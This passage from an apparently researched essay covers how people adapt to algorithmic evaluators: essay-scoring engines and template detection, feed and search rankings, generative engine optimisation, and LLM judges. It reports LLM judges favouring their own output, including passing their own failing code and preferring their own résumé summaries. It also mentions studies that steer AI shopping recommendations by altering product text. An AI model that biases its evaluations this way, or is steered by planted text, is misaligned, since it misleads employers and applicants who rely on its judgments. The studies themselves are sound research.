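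Perelman replied that ETS had solved a problem that did not exist, because no candidate can run BABEL in an examination room. Real students add what the engine rewards, such as extra length and memorised rare words, to their own writing, and a detector trained on pure gibberish would almost certainly miss their essays. Cahill and colleagues partly agree. They call BABEL an extreme case and expect essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to identify, though they doubt that such essays would fool e-rater as well.

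ETS researchers tested one of the milder tricks by replacing up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the e-rater scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and that a coached student could replace more.

ETS's own research provides better evidence that coaching affects e-rater. Perelman quotes a 2012 study in which ETS researchers found that e-rater gave GRE essays from mainland China over half a point more, on average, than human raters did. One possible explanation they considered was that coaching schools there had students memorise long passages. A human rater who recognised such a passage as slightly off topic might mark it down, whereas e-rater would reward its grammar and structure. The researchers had not traced the passages. If this explanation is right, coaching was already causing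 human and machine scores to diverge for a large group of real candidates two years before BABEL.

### The Pearson Test of English

Memorised passages became a much bigger problem for the Pearson Test of English (PTE Academic). Universities use the test for admission, and Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom accept it for visas. Software has done most of the scoring since Pearson launched the test in 2009. One task is an argumentative essay of 200 to 300 words, and essays outside that range lose marks, so the padding that helped BABEL would not work.

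Candidates can't memorise an essay for every question in a large pool, but they can memorise a template, which is a ready-made essay with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from the web. Its first sentence refers to "a colossal upsurge in the number of people" who hold some belief, with a gap where the candidate fills in the belief. The remaining sentences use advanced vocabulary, are properly linked and are general enough to suit nearly any topic. Forums, influencers and preparation companies promote such templates as a sure way to get a high score.

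Pearson's original software gave zero to essays that were plainly off topic. But Hughes and Clesham (2024) explain in a Pearson white paper, *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, that templates became sophisticated enough to look relevant to both people and the software when read in isolation. Samant and colleagues, most of them also at Pearson, report that a human rater who sees a template for the first time often gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt. The rater realises only after seeing nearly the same words several times that the earlier essays should have been marked down too.

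In 2022 Pearson introduced a template detector that could reduce a score to zero without human involvement. The version that Samant and colleagues describe compares each essay with a list of known templates and with the wording of the question, then measures how much of the text matches neither and is therefore probably the candidate's own. Pearson can add new templates to the list without retraining the model.

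Experts sorted 319 essays by whether they contained little or no template text, some, or a lot. The researchers trained the detector on 213 of these to pick out the essays with a lot, and tested it on the other 106. It flagged 32 essays, all of which the experts had put in that group, so its precision was 100%. But the group contained 55 test essays, so its recall, the share of them that it caught, was only 58.2%. Pearson had set the threshold high to avoid punishing honest candidates. With only 32 flagged essays, the perfect precision is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9% among flagged essays.

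The experts' labels are uncertain. When two people judged 4,000 other essays as templated or not, they agreed on 77%. Essays are supposed to contain some stock phrases, such as "in conclusion", so people differ on how much borrowed text is too much. Hughes and Clesham note that an essay without any stock phrases would be worse.

This complicates Pearson's claim that the system makes no false accusations. Hughes and Clesham report a check on 2,000 essays, in which two raters agreed on 1,530. The detector had flagged 16 essays that both raters had passed. Pearson staff reviewed the 16, found a significant amount of known template text in each, and decided that the detector had been right. It may well have been, since people often fail to recognise templates. But Pearson was using human judgment to validate the detector, and it sided with the detector when the two conflicted.

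After the first release, the share of essays that the detector flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues doubted that candidates had given up templates. They looked at recent essays and social media and found that candidates had switched to new ones. Influencers were telling their followers that the "algorithm had changed". Pearson added the new templates to its list and built software to find more of them in candidates' answers. Detections jumped after each new release, then declined again as news of the change spread. Samant and colleagues show this pattern over several months but withhold the percentages and dates as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't tell how large the swings were.

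The advice to candidates also changed. Online videos increasingly warned that a template alone would not get a high score, and advised viewers to write about the actual question, put more than single words into the gaps and avoid errors in what they added. Samant and colleagues found this encouraging because it amounts to advice to answer the question in correct English. They did not count the videos, and advice on how to fill the gaps in a template is still advice to use one. Still, a candidate who follows it has to write more English than before. The detector made relying on a template alone less rewarding, as a designer would want when people divide their effort between gaming the test and improving their English.

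### Human checks from August 2025

In 2024, Pearson gave part of the scoring back to people, who began checking the content of answers to two speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture. According to its *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*, updated in 2025, Pearson has extended these checks to seven question types, including the essay. For the essay, an expert also reviews the structure and range of language. In the guide's example of a speaking task, if the first human rater disagrees with the software about content, a second one decides.

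An answer so heavily memorised that it doesn't address the question gets zero for content, and then zero for everything else. This rule was already in the 2024 guide. The newer guide also has a detailed six-point scale for essay content, on which an essay of "largely generic statements" scores 2.

The changes took effect on 7 August 2025, together with two new speaking tasks. Pearson (2025) described the scoring changes as AI working with human experts "to better detect copied or unoriginal responses". Pearson's *Updates to PTE Academic* promises candidates that humans will never check their pronunciation or fluency, and says the changes will not affect how they prepare. E2Language's *How to Score High in PTE 2025*, however, tells readers that the test now puts more emphasis on relevance and originality, and that they need to adjust their approach. Such advice shows that coaches responded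 to the changes, but not that candidates' English improved.

In this case, adaptation did force a fairly deep revision. Besides blocking particular texts, Pearson changed who judges content and spelled out what good content is. It kept the essay task, which Hughes and Clesham recognise as part of the problem, since every major English test has one and templates exist for all of them. They would like tasks that are harder to prepare for with a script, but expect highly motivated candidates to learn to game those too.

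The human checks may not stay independent of the software for long. In the 2024 arrangement for speaking tasks, raters see a label from the detector, such as "Significant evidence of gaming", before they decide, and Pearson plans to use their decisions to improve the detector. Showing raters the label makes sense because no individual rater can keep up with all the templates in circulation. But if raters tend to follow it, the detector will learn partly from its own earlier output.

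### How machine-scored tests affect teaching

Language-testing researchers call the effect of a test on teaching and learning washback. It is positive when preparing for the test also teaches the language, and negative when it takes time away from learning. Pearson funded some research on the washback of its own test, including a study by Knoch and four colleagues (2020) of people who had taken it more than once. The researchers concluded that Australia's demanding requirements for permanent residency encourage learners to "adopt whatever strategy they perceive to be effective" (quoted in Hughes and Clesham), whether or not it helps them learn English.

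On this account, the main cause is the residency rule, not the software. Hughes and Clesham also cite the testing researcher Anthony Green, who argued in 2013 that a test's format may matter little compared with how much depends on the result. Coaching for human examiners is older than e-rater. Perelman recalls a 1983 report about placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch that used the same linking words in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers noticed at once, but Perelman argues that an engine would have rewarded the linking words.

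Perelman expects washback, the effect of a test on teaching, to be worse when machines do the scoring, because teachers would have to drill word lists and teach students to inflate their prose. Perelman also thinks the result would be unfair to poorer students. They would believe ETS, which told GRE candidates that scoring emphasised critical thinking over grammar and mechanics, while students who could pay for coaching would learn what e-rater measures. Perelman bases these predictions on how the engine works and reports no classroom observations.

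Hughes and Clesham describe some coaching that seems specific to machines. Candidates have learned to speak like a robot or unnaturally fast, or to imitate a British accent, because somebody told them the scoring system prefers it. Some give only part of an answer to leave less room for errors, and others repeat phrases to avoid any silence. Hughes and Clesham attribute all this to incorrect assumptions about the software. Goergen and colleagues found similar behavior among job applicants, who adapted to criteria they had only imagined, but here people are paying for lessons in it.

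### State tests and large language models

Some American states now use automated engines to score most of the essays in their tests. In New Jersey, software alone scored about 90% of student essays in 2025, according to Government Technology. Texas introduced an automated engine in December 2023. The state trained it on 3,000 essays that people had scored, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*. Both states say their engines do not use generative AI, and the Texas agency adds that its engine does not learn from one answer to the next. Changes in how students write therefore can't alter the Texas engine during a test season, but they can still change what its scores mean.

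Texas schools are increasingly asking for a human to rescore students' answers. Menchaca (2026) reported the rise for The Texas Tribune in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, and Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) relays the figures. Schools made 2,758 requests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026, about one for every five requests. Software had given 58% of the scores that were raised, and people had given 42%. People review only about a quarter of all scores, so the software's larger share doesn't prove that it is the worse marker. Schools also choose which answers to send back, so the figures don't allow a fair comparison either way. They do show that a second reading by a person often changes the score, whether software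 or a person gave the first one.

Large language models (LLMs) now supplement the older engines in reproducing human ratings, according to the Center for Assessment (2026). They are also used in classrooms. EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026) reports that a grading tool for teachers came within one point of the official Texas score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers. The study is the company's own, and a margin of one point is generous on a short scale. More relevant here, the company markets the tool on its agreement with the state's scores, so a teacher who uses it all year will be giving students practice in whatever the state's scoring rewards.

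LLMs not fitted to human scores seem to reward somewhat different things from the older engines. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared several of them with human raters on essays from seven questions. The human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, while the median for the models was 0.42. The models agreed best with the human raters on the questions where the human scores depended least on length.

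That finding may mean that people overrate long essays, in which case the models may be the better judges, and fitting them more closely to human scores would teach them the human bias. But students who write well also tend to write more in a fixed time, so some of the link between length and human scores is probably deserved. Agreement between the models and human markers can't settle which is right, for the same reason that it couldn't with e-rater. Human marks also still track the older features. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that average word length and the share of rare words were among the best predictors of examiners' vocabulary marks, so an engine fitted to those marks would learn to reward those features again.

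LLMs also differ from each other. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* found that some score more harshly than people and others more leniently. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that a model's bias varies with the trait it is scoring, and that models tended to be strict about mechanics. Adapting to one model may therefore help students less when their school switches to another.

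The cruder tricks work less well on at least one newer system. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, altered short essay-like answers to a test of judgment in everyday situations and gave them to an LLM-based scorer. Meaningless padding, spelling mistakes and fancier wording generally made little difference to the score. Repeating large passages within an answer lowered the score on average, whereas earlier studies had found that it could fool older engines. Off-topic answers scored much lower. Essays generated by BABEL would probably score badly on this system.

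A good template might do better, since it is fluent and looks relevant, and AI now makes such text easy to produce. ETS's *AI Assisted Writing Implications for Automated Scoring* points out that correct grammar and clear organisation used to be indirect signs of good reasoning, because students who managed them often reasoned well too. A student using generative AI can now produce both without the reasoning. Walsh and Ivan tested alterations that researchers had thought of in advance. Pearson's engine also handled plainly irrelevant answers well in early research, but candidates and coaches who had years to practise later came up with templates that got past it.

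## Writers and producers competing for an algorithm's ranking

Producers compete for places in a ranking because only one page can come first in a list of search results, and people have time for only so many videos. The best thing for a producer to make therefore depends on what the others make. If every cooking channel publishes ten-minute recipes, a one-minute recipe may stand out, but it won't once the others have copied it. A new ranking rule can also affect producers who pay no attention to it, since they may lose viewers to those who do. By contrast, a student who memorises a template for an English test doesn't lower anyone else's mark, because the scoring engine could give every candidate full marks if they all wrote well enough.

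### When producers converge and when they specialise

Theorists model this competition as a game. Producers choose what to make, the algorithm divides people's attention among the producers, and people watch or read what it shows them. The theorists then look for an equilibrium, in which no producer could do better by making something else if the others changed nothing.

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) represents each user and each piece of content as a list of numbers. A film might have 3 for drama and 1 for comedy, and a user might give drama a weight of 2 and comedy a weight of 1. The film's value to that user is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. The platform shows each user the film with the highest value for them. A producer's profit is the number of users who are shown its film minus the cost of making it. That cost is the film's overall size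 raised to a power *β*. In the simplest version, size is the square root of the sum of the film's squared numbers. The higher *β* is, the more steeply the cost rises as a film gets better.

Suppose half the users care only about drama and half only about comedy. A film with 1 for drama and 0 for comedy costs 1, whatever *β* is. A film with 1 for both has a size of √2 and can compete for twice as many users. If *β* is 1, the mixed film costs about 1.4, which is cheaper per user than a pure drama. If *β* is 3, it costs about 2.8, so it is cheaper to make one drama and one comedy. The two options cost the same when *β* is 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when *β* is 2 or less, there is an equilibrium in which every producer makes the same blend of drama and comedy, and the films differ only in quality. They also prove that producers always specialise when *β* is above 2.

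The threshold between converging and specialising depends on how much users' tastes overlap. For two equal groups of users whose preferences are drawn as arrows at an angle *θ*, it is 2/(1 − cos *θ*). That gives 2 for groups with nothing in common (90 degrees) and 4 for groups at 60 degrees, and it rises without limit as the groups become identical. Producers therefore specialise when tastes differ and pleasing everyone at once is expensive; otherwise they converge. The number of producers doesn't affect the threshold, so a thousand studios may all make the same kind of film. Competition within that single genre would drive their profits to zero, whereas specialists can make a profit.

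In this model the platform knows exactly what each user values and always shows the best match. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) lets the platform spread attention more widely. Each item's chance of reaching a user is proportional to exp(score/*τ*), where *τ* is a setting called the temperature. If two videos score 0.9 and 0.6 for a viewer, the better match gets about 95% of the exposure when *τ* is 0.1, but only 57% when *τ* is 1. Platforms have a good reason to spread attention, because it lets them explore, or try out items whose appeal they don't yet know.

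Hron and colleagues find that exploration discourages unusual content, even though it gives such content more chances to be shown. At a high temperature, which means more exploration, a video made for a small group often goes to people outside the group, while the group itself often sees something else, so producers do better with broadly appealing videos. At a low temperature, producers can count on reaching their niche and have a reason to keep serving it. When Hron and colleagues simulated producers using real film and music ratings, the producers converged on similar content at a temperature of 1, whether there were 10 of them or 100. But at low temperatures the game may have no equilibrium, and producers may go on changing their content indefinitely.

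Platforms usually test a change to their algorithm on a random sample of users and compare them with everyone else. Hron and colleagues point out that platforms can't learn much about producers from such a test. A producer makes the same video for both groups, and may take longer to adapt than the test lasts. A change could therefore do well in testing, while the videos are still those made for the old algorithm, and do badly a year later.

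In both models, producers are far better informed than real ones are. Hron and colleagues concede that their least realistic assumption is that producers fully control how the algorithm represents their work. A video maker can change a video's title or length, but usually doesn't know how that changes the numbers that represent the video inside the recommender.

### Copying the winner

Producers who don't know how an algorithm ranks texts can still see which ones rank highest. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues studied how writers use this information in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017). They had 52 students write texts of up to 150 words for 31 search queries. Usually five students competed for the same query, over eight rounds, and high rankings counted towards their course grades. After each round the students saw everyone's texts and the ranking, but the researchers never told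 them how the ranking worked. An exact copy of another text was ranked last.

The students imitated the winners. Raifer and colleagues looked at texts that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. These texts had become more like earlier winners on features such as the share of query words, whether they had started out above or below the winners' level. The researchers then trained a program to predict which of the previous losers would win next, based on how each text had changed and how close it had come to the last winner. The program was given no information about the ranking formula, but it classified 87.8% of texts correctly, compared with 75.3% for predicting that every text would lose.

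Raifer and colleagues also explain why imitation makes sense. Suppose the ranker gives its highest score to texts with a particular share of query words, and lower scores the further a text is from that share in either direction. If a text with 5% query words loses to one with 10%, the ideal share must be above 5%, or the first text would have won. The loser should therefore increase its share, and moving towards 10% is safer than overshooting it. Raifer and colleagues prove that if writers want to limit how much they could come to regret their choice, there is an equilibrium in which losers move towards the last winner's share and winners keep theirs. The actual ranker was more complicated, but the students behaved much as the theory predicts.

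A writer who copies a top-ranked text after losing to it can't tell which features made it win, so features that didn't affect the ranking can spread too. After enough rounds, these features will be common among the top texts, and newcomers will have even more reason to copy them.

Some evidence suggests the same behaviour occurs outside the classroom. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found that web pages that rose to first place for a query had become more similar to pages that ranked highly for it in the past. But websites change for many reasons, so this doesn't establish that their owners were copying. In *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), 84 students wrote texts that had to rank well for three related queries at once. Some of the competitions used a ranker built on BERT, an early language model. According to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*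 (2025), researchers have seen losers imitate winners in contests among people, among AI agents, and between the two.

For *CSP* (2025), Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues replaced the students with small language models, each playing a character such as an English teacher or a professional editor. Two of their three rankers also used language models, which converted the query and each text into lists of numbers to compare them. The texts became more alike over 30 rounds, and were more alike than those in an earlier student competition with the same ranker. When Google's Gemma 2 wrote the texts, groups of five ended up with about 2.5 different texts on average.

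Some of this similarity comes from the design of the contests, in which every author was the same model playing a different character. The choice of author model also affected the dynamics more than the choice of ranker did. So when many people write with the same AI tool, their work may become uniform even if the evaluator does little to encourage it. Despite the similarity, crowd workers rated the quality of the models' winning texts higher than that of the students' texts, at between 2.3 and 2.7 out of 3 compared with about 2.1. When the researchers told the models not to copy each other, the ratings tended to be lower.

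### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a major change to the News Feed, the site's personalised stream of posts. It would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family over videos and articles that people consume passively. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that the company also had a less public motive. Users were commenting and posting less, and staff feared that those users might eventually leave.

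Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30 points. These values did not distinguish friendly comments from furious ones. It then applied multipliers based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a post with 1,000 likes earned 1,000 points, while a post with 100 likes and 100 significant comments earned 3,100.

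That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care were doing poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

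Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

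This is good evidence of what publishers and parties told Facebook, but weaker evidence of what they did. BuzzFeed depended on the site for traffic and wanted the change reversed. A party may blame an algorithm to excuse its own nasty campaign, and the 80% figure is an unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour. But the publishers and parties were admitting to something unflattering, and Facebook's data scientists found their complaints credible. The data scientists concluded in internal memos that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices.

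An outside analysis of Polish parties' posts supports only part of the story. Dominik Batorski of the analytics company Sotrender did the analysis for The Washington Post, in a report republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). A mix of positive and negative posts had done well before 2018, but negative posts were more likely to get many shares afterward, so the reward for negativity does seem to have grown. However, Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and parties may have left the attacks to other accounts.

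The supply of posts can also change without anyone changing their style. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected posts from public pages and groups that more than 1,100 Americans followed. They found that the political share of these posts rose sharply after the 2018 update because there were fewer non-political posts. They counted the posts available from these sources, not the ones Facebook displayed, so one possible explanation is that non-political pages posted less once fewer people saw their work.

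Facebook's change succeeded by the company's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using the site each day, although they spent less time there. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the boost it gave to posts likely to be reshared in long chains, but only for civic and health topics. An employee who proposed extending this noted afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", referring to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric. The company was thus using the MSI score to decide whether to change how it rewarded MSI. If angry posts produced a lot of comments, any fix that reduced those posts would look like a loss.

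By October 2020, Facebook had cut the value of an angry reaction in its ranking from 5 points to zero. In 2021 it began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, after user surveys and public criticism of its role in the lead-up to the attack on the US Capitol. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz et al., 2025) studied more than five million posts from 40 news organisations and found that Facebook later made news less visible. Facebook could therefore revise its criteria, but most of the pressure to do so came from evidence outside the engagement figures, and it took years to have much effect.

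### Following the algorithm or the audience

The parties and publishers may have been following their audiences rather than the algorithm. People did comment on angry posts, and newspapers knew that outrage sells long before Facebook existed. The two influences are hard to separate because an engagement-based ranking depends partly on what the audience does.

Even so, somebody has to choose which of the audience's actions count and by how much. The same tastes would have produced a different News Feed if a comment had been worth 2 points instead of 30. The surveys also suggest that people did not always want to see what they responded to, so a publisher who chased comments could be following the audience's reactions without giving it what it wanted.

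There are theoretical reasons why a platform might not rank content purely by its users' tastes. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that is funded by advertising and needs people to keep making content. Exposure motivates these creators, and their content draws more attention to the platform. The best algorithm for such a platform recommends some content that, taken alone, leaves viewers worse off. It does this even with complete information, so better data would not close the gap between the ranking and viewers' tastes.

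The student competitions most cleanly separate the ranker's influence from the audience's, because they had no audience. Raifer and colleagues did have people check for texts stuffed with query words, but no readers clicked, commented or bought anything. The students still changed their writing to suit the ranker, which shows that a ranking can cause imitation by itself. The competitions don't show how much this matters on a real platform, where writers also care about their readers.

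*Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) counted visits from Facebook and Twitter to 136 news sites between August 2017 and March 2018. Facebook changed its algorithm twice in this period. In December 2017 it demoted "engagement bait", meaning posts that beg for likes, votes or shares, and at the end of January 2018 it began promoting posts from friends and family. Twitter did not change its algorithm, so it served as a comparison, because a change in the public's interest in news should have changed visits from both platforms.

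After the change to engagement bait, visits from Facebook fell by about 14% relative to visits from Twitter, although the estimate is only marginally significant. Newer sites lost more. There was some evidence that sites with better search engine optimisation (adjusting pages to rank higher in search results) recovered faster. This suggests that skill at adapting to algorithms carries over from one platform to another, and that audience tastes alone don't determine who gets read.

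The better-known friends-and-family change had no measurable effect on visits. The estimate is a 4% fall, with a margin of error from about a 19% fall to about a 14% rise. Hagey and Horwitz report much larger losses, such as a 46% fall in traffic to the right-wing site Breitbart in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. Those figures have no comparison group, so they may include a general loss of interest in news. But Chiou and Tucker's data stop two months after the change and measure visits rather than what publishers wrote. No study of the Facebook case has yet held the audience fixed and shown producers changing their content.

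### Writing for AI answer engines

AI systems that search the web and write an answer usually cite only a few pages. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or editing pages so that these systems use and cite them. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues formalised the idea in a 2024 paper. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2024 experiments as showing that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page could make it substantially more visible in the answers.

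Writers no longer have to find such tricks by hand. Gao and colleagues describe AutoGEO, a 2025 method that works out a particular AI engine's preferences and rewrites pages to match them. They also describe FeatGEO, a 2026 method meant to win citations without lowering quality. *RLRF* (2025) trains language models to write for a ranker, using its rankings as feedback. The trained models outperformed models that had only seen examples in their prompts.

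Most of this research is about how one page can improve its ranking. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when many pages are repeatedly revised to rank higher at the same time. They took pages from six areas, including retail, news and debate, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rank between five and ten of them for each query. They then used a simple statistical model to find which five of 25 features best distinguished the top tenth of pages from the rest. An OpenAI model rewrote a random selection of the losing pages, about 29% per round, to make them more like the winners on those features. After 20 rounds, the researchers compared the results with quality scores from a third company's model, which they had checked against human ratings.

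In all six areas, resembling the winners became a poorer sign of quality. In retail, the correlation between the two fell from 0.110 to 0.063. When the researchers had pages rewritten towards randomly chosen targets instead, it barely changed, from 0.096 to 0.097. In news, it fell by 0.104, compared with 0.036 for random targets. Rewriting to rank higher therefore weakened the correlation more than rewriting in itself did. But the correlations were weak from the start, so the winning features had never been a strong sign of quality.

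The pages did not get noticeably worse, with average quality staying about the same in several areas and rising in retail. They also didn't become much more alike, even though the H in CHASE stands for "homogenization". That may be because the pages moved towards a few measured features, whereas the students could borrow from the winning text. The ranker stayed the same throughout, so the simulation didn't test whether updating it would correct the drift or add to it.

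In some areas, features such as citations and named sources were associated with lower rankings after controlling for the other features, which seems at odds with the early advice on GEO. Gao and colleagues warn that this association may not be causal. If it is, writers who want to be visible would have a reason to remove the evidence that lets readers check a claim.

Sellers have an interest in these methods because shoppers can now ask an AI agent to choose or even buy products for them. A person may skim the description and look at the photographs, but a language model can take the whole text into account. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju, who changed a language model's recommendations by altering product descriptions, and a 2026 method called CORE that manipulates product rankings in AI search. These research demonstrations show that the tactic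 can work, but not how many sellers use it. In the retail part of the CHASE simulation, winning descriptions increasingly stood out for their structure, which includes length, headings and lists. Any seller can easily copy such features without improving the product.

Optimised pages can also crowd out other sources without making answers less accurate. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) describes an experiment that gradually added AI-written pages in the style of search engine optimisation to a collection. When these pages made up half of the collection, they accounted for more than 68% of the results from a traditional keyword ranker and 76% of those from a language model. The share of correct answers rose only slightly, from about 68% to 70%, because the new pages were well written and on topic. An operator who checked only accuracy would have seen a small improvement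 and missed that people had written a shrinking share of the results.

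## When the same AI models help write the work and judge it

The coaches, publishers and sellers in the earlier cases had to work out or guess what an evaluator rewards. People judged by an LLM can skip that step. An applicant who suspects that an employer screens résumés with a particular language model can ask the same model to rewrite the résumé. The training that shaped the model's judgments also shaped how it writes, so the applicant doesn't need to know the criteria. Many people will do this without thinking about the evaluator, since they already use these models to edit their writing.

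The short cut works only if models tend to approve of their own writing, or of writing like it.

### Why a model might favour its own text

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above comparable text by others. A model that writes well should rate its own text highly, so a test for this bias has to separate it from real differences in quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this by using tasks where a program can check the answer, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. Most of the 12 models they studied were more likely to pass failing code by mistake if they had written it themselves. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code at 20 times the rate for unrelated models' code, but these mistakes were rare, as 97% of its verdicts were correct. On a test of following instructions, the bias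 was statistically significant for only two models.

An LLM judge may favour its own text because that text is familiar to it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises research in which LLM judges gave higher ratings to text that was more predictable to them, even when a different model had written it. The judge may also recognise the text as its own. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

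*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of being told whose work it is. The judges rated selections that they or other models had made, so there was no writing style to recognise. A judge's own selections should still have seemed the most familiar, but the judges did not significantly favour them after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Labels marking the work as the judge's own or another's did change the ratings. This is evidence against familiarity as the reason judges favour their own work, though familiar wording may still matter when a judge reads prose.

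Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that much apparent self-preference is just uncertainty. A judge that has answered a hard question badly may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so it will sometimes choose its own bad answer by chance. To control for this, they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked how often the judge chose it. On one set of open-ended questions, a small Llama model chose its own inferior answer about 39% of the time, but that was only 6.8 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior answers. In reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance, but some bias remained.

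Who benefits from adapting depends on which of these explanations is right. If judges reward familiar text, anyone who writes in the model's style benefits, including people who picked it up by reading a lot of AI output. If judges reward text they recognise as their own, the people who benefit are mainly those who use the same model. If the cause is uncertainty, rewriting with the judge's own model brings no special advantage.

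### Résumés written and screened by the same model

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested how self-preference could affect job applicants. They used 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, written by people before language models were widely used. The researchers removed the summary at the top of each résumé, gave the rest to a model and asked it to write a new summary of ordinary length. The same model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person's career, its own and the human one.

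In the February 2026 version of the study, the larger models' self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% after statistical controls for writing quality. Each figure is the gap between two selection rates, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Smaller models showed much less bias, and the smallest showed none. The exact figures depend on the analysis. Xu and colleagues gave a range of 68% to 92% in the October 2025 version.

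The controls covered features such as length, tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé, which may not capture everything that makes a summary good. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare some of the summaries without knowing who had written them. Even when they judged the human summary better, the three models in this check consistently chose their own. The check was small, as each person compared only 30 pairs.

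The advantage may not depend on using the same model as the employer. When models had to choose between their own summary and another model's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12% to 15.5%, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's. Xu and colleagues did not have a model judge a human summary against one written by a different model, so their results can't separate a preference for the judge's own text from a preference for AI-written text in general. If the preference is for AI-written text in general, applicants could use any good model without having to guess which one an employer uses.

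They then simulated shortlisting. In each run, five candidates entered twice, once with the human summary and once with the evaluator's, and the evaluator picked four of the ten résumés for interview. An unbiased evaluator would on average have picked two of each kind. Depending on the occupation, résumés with the evaluator's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car repair.

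In these simulations, half the résumés had AI summaries. If every applicant used the model, none would gain an advantage, but anyone who stopped using it would probably fall behind. This resembles the coached entrance test, where qualified applicants had to pay for coaching to keep their places. Xu and colleagues suggest that a dominant model's style could become entrenched among applicants over repeated rounds of hiring, but they did not simulate repeated rounds.

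The researchers tried two simple ways to reduce the bias. In the first, they told the evaluator to consider only a résumé's content and ignore whether a person or an AI had written it. In the second, they added two small models with little self-preference and took a majority vote.

| Evaluator | Self-preference at first | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
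| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote reduced the bias more, but two weak models can outvote a strong one, so the employer may lose some good judgment. Pombal and colleagues also found that panels of judges reduced self-preference without removing it. Including accurate judges in the panels helped most.

### Research papers rewritten for AI reviewers

Scientific conferences ask several researchers to review each submitted paper, and many reviewers now use language models. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. A commercial detector had labelled 21% of them as entirely AI-generated.

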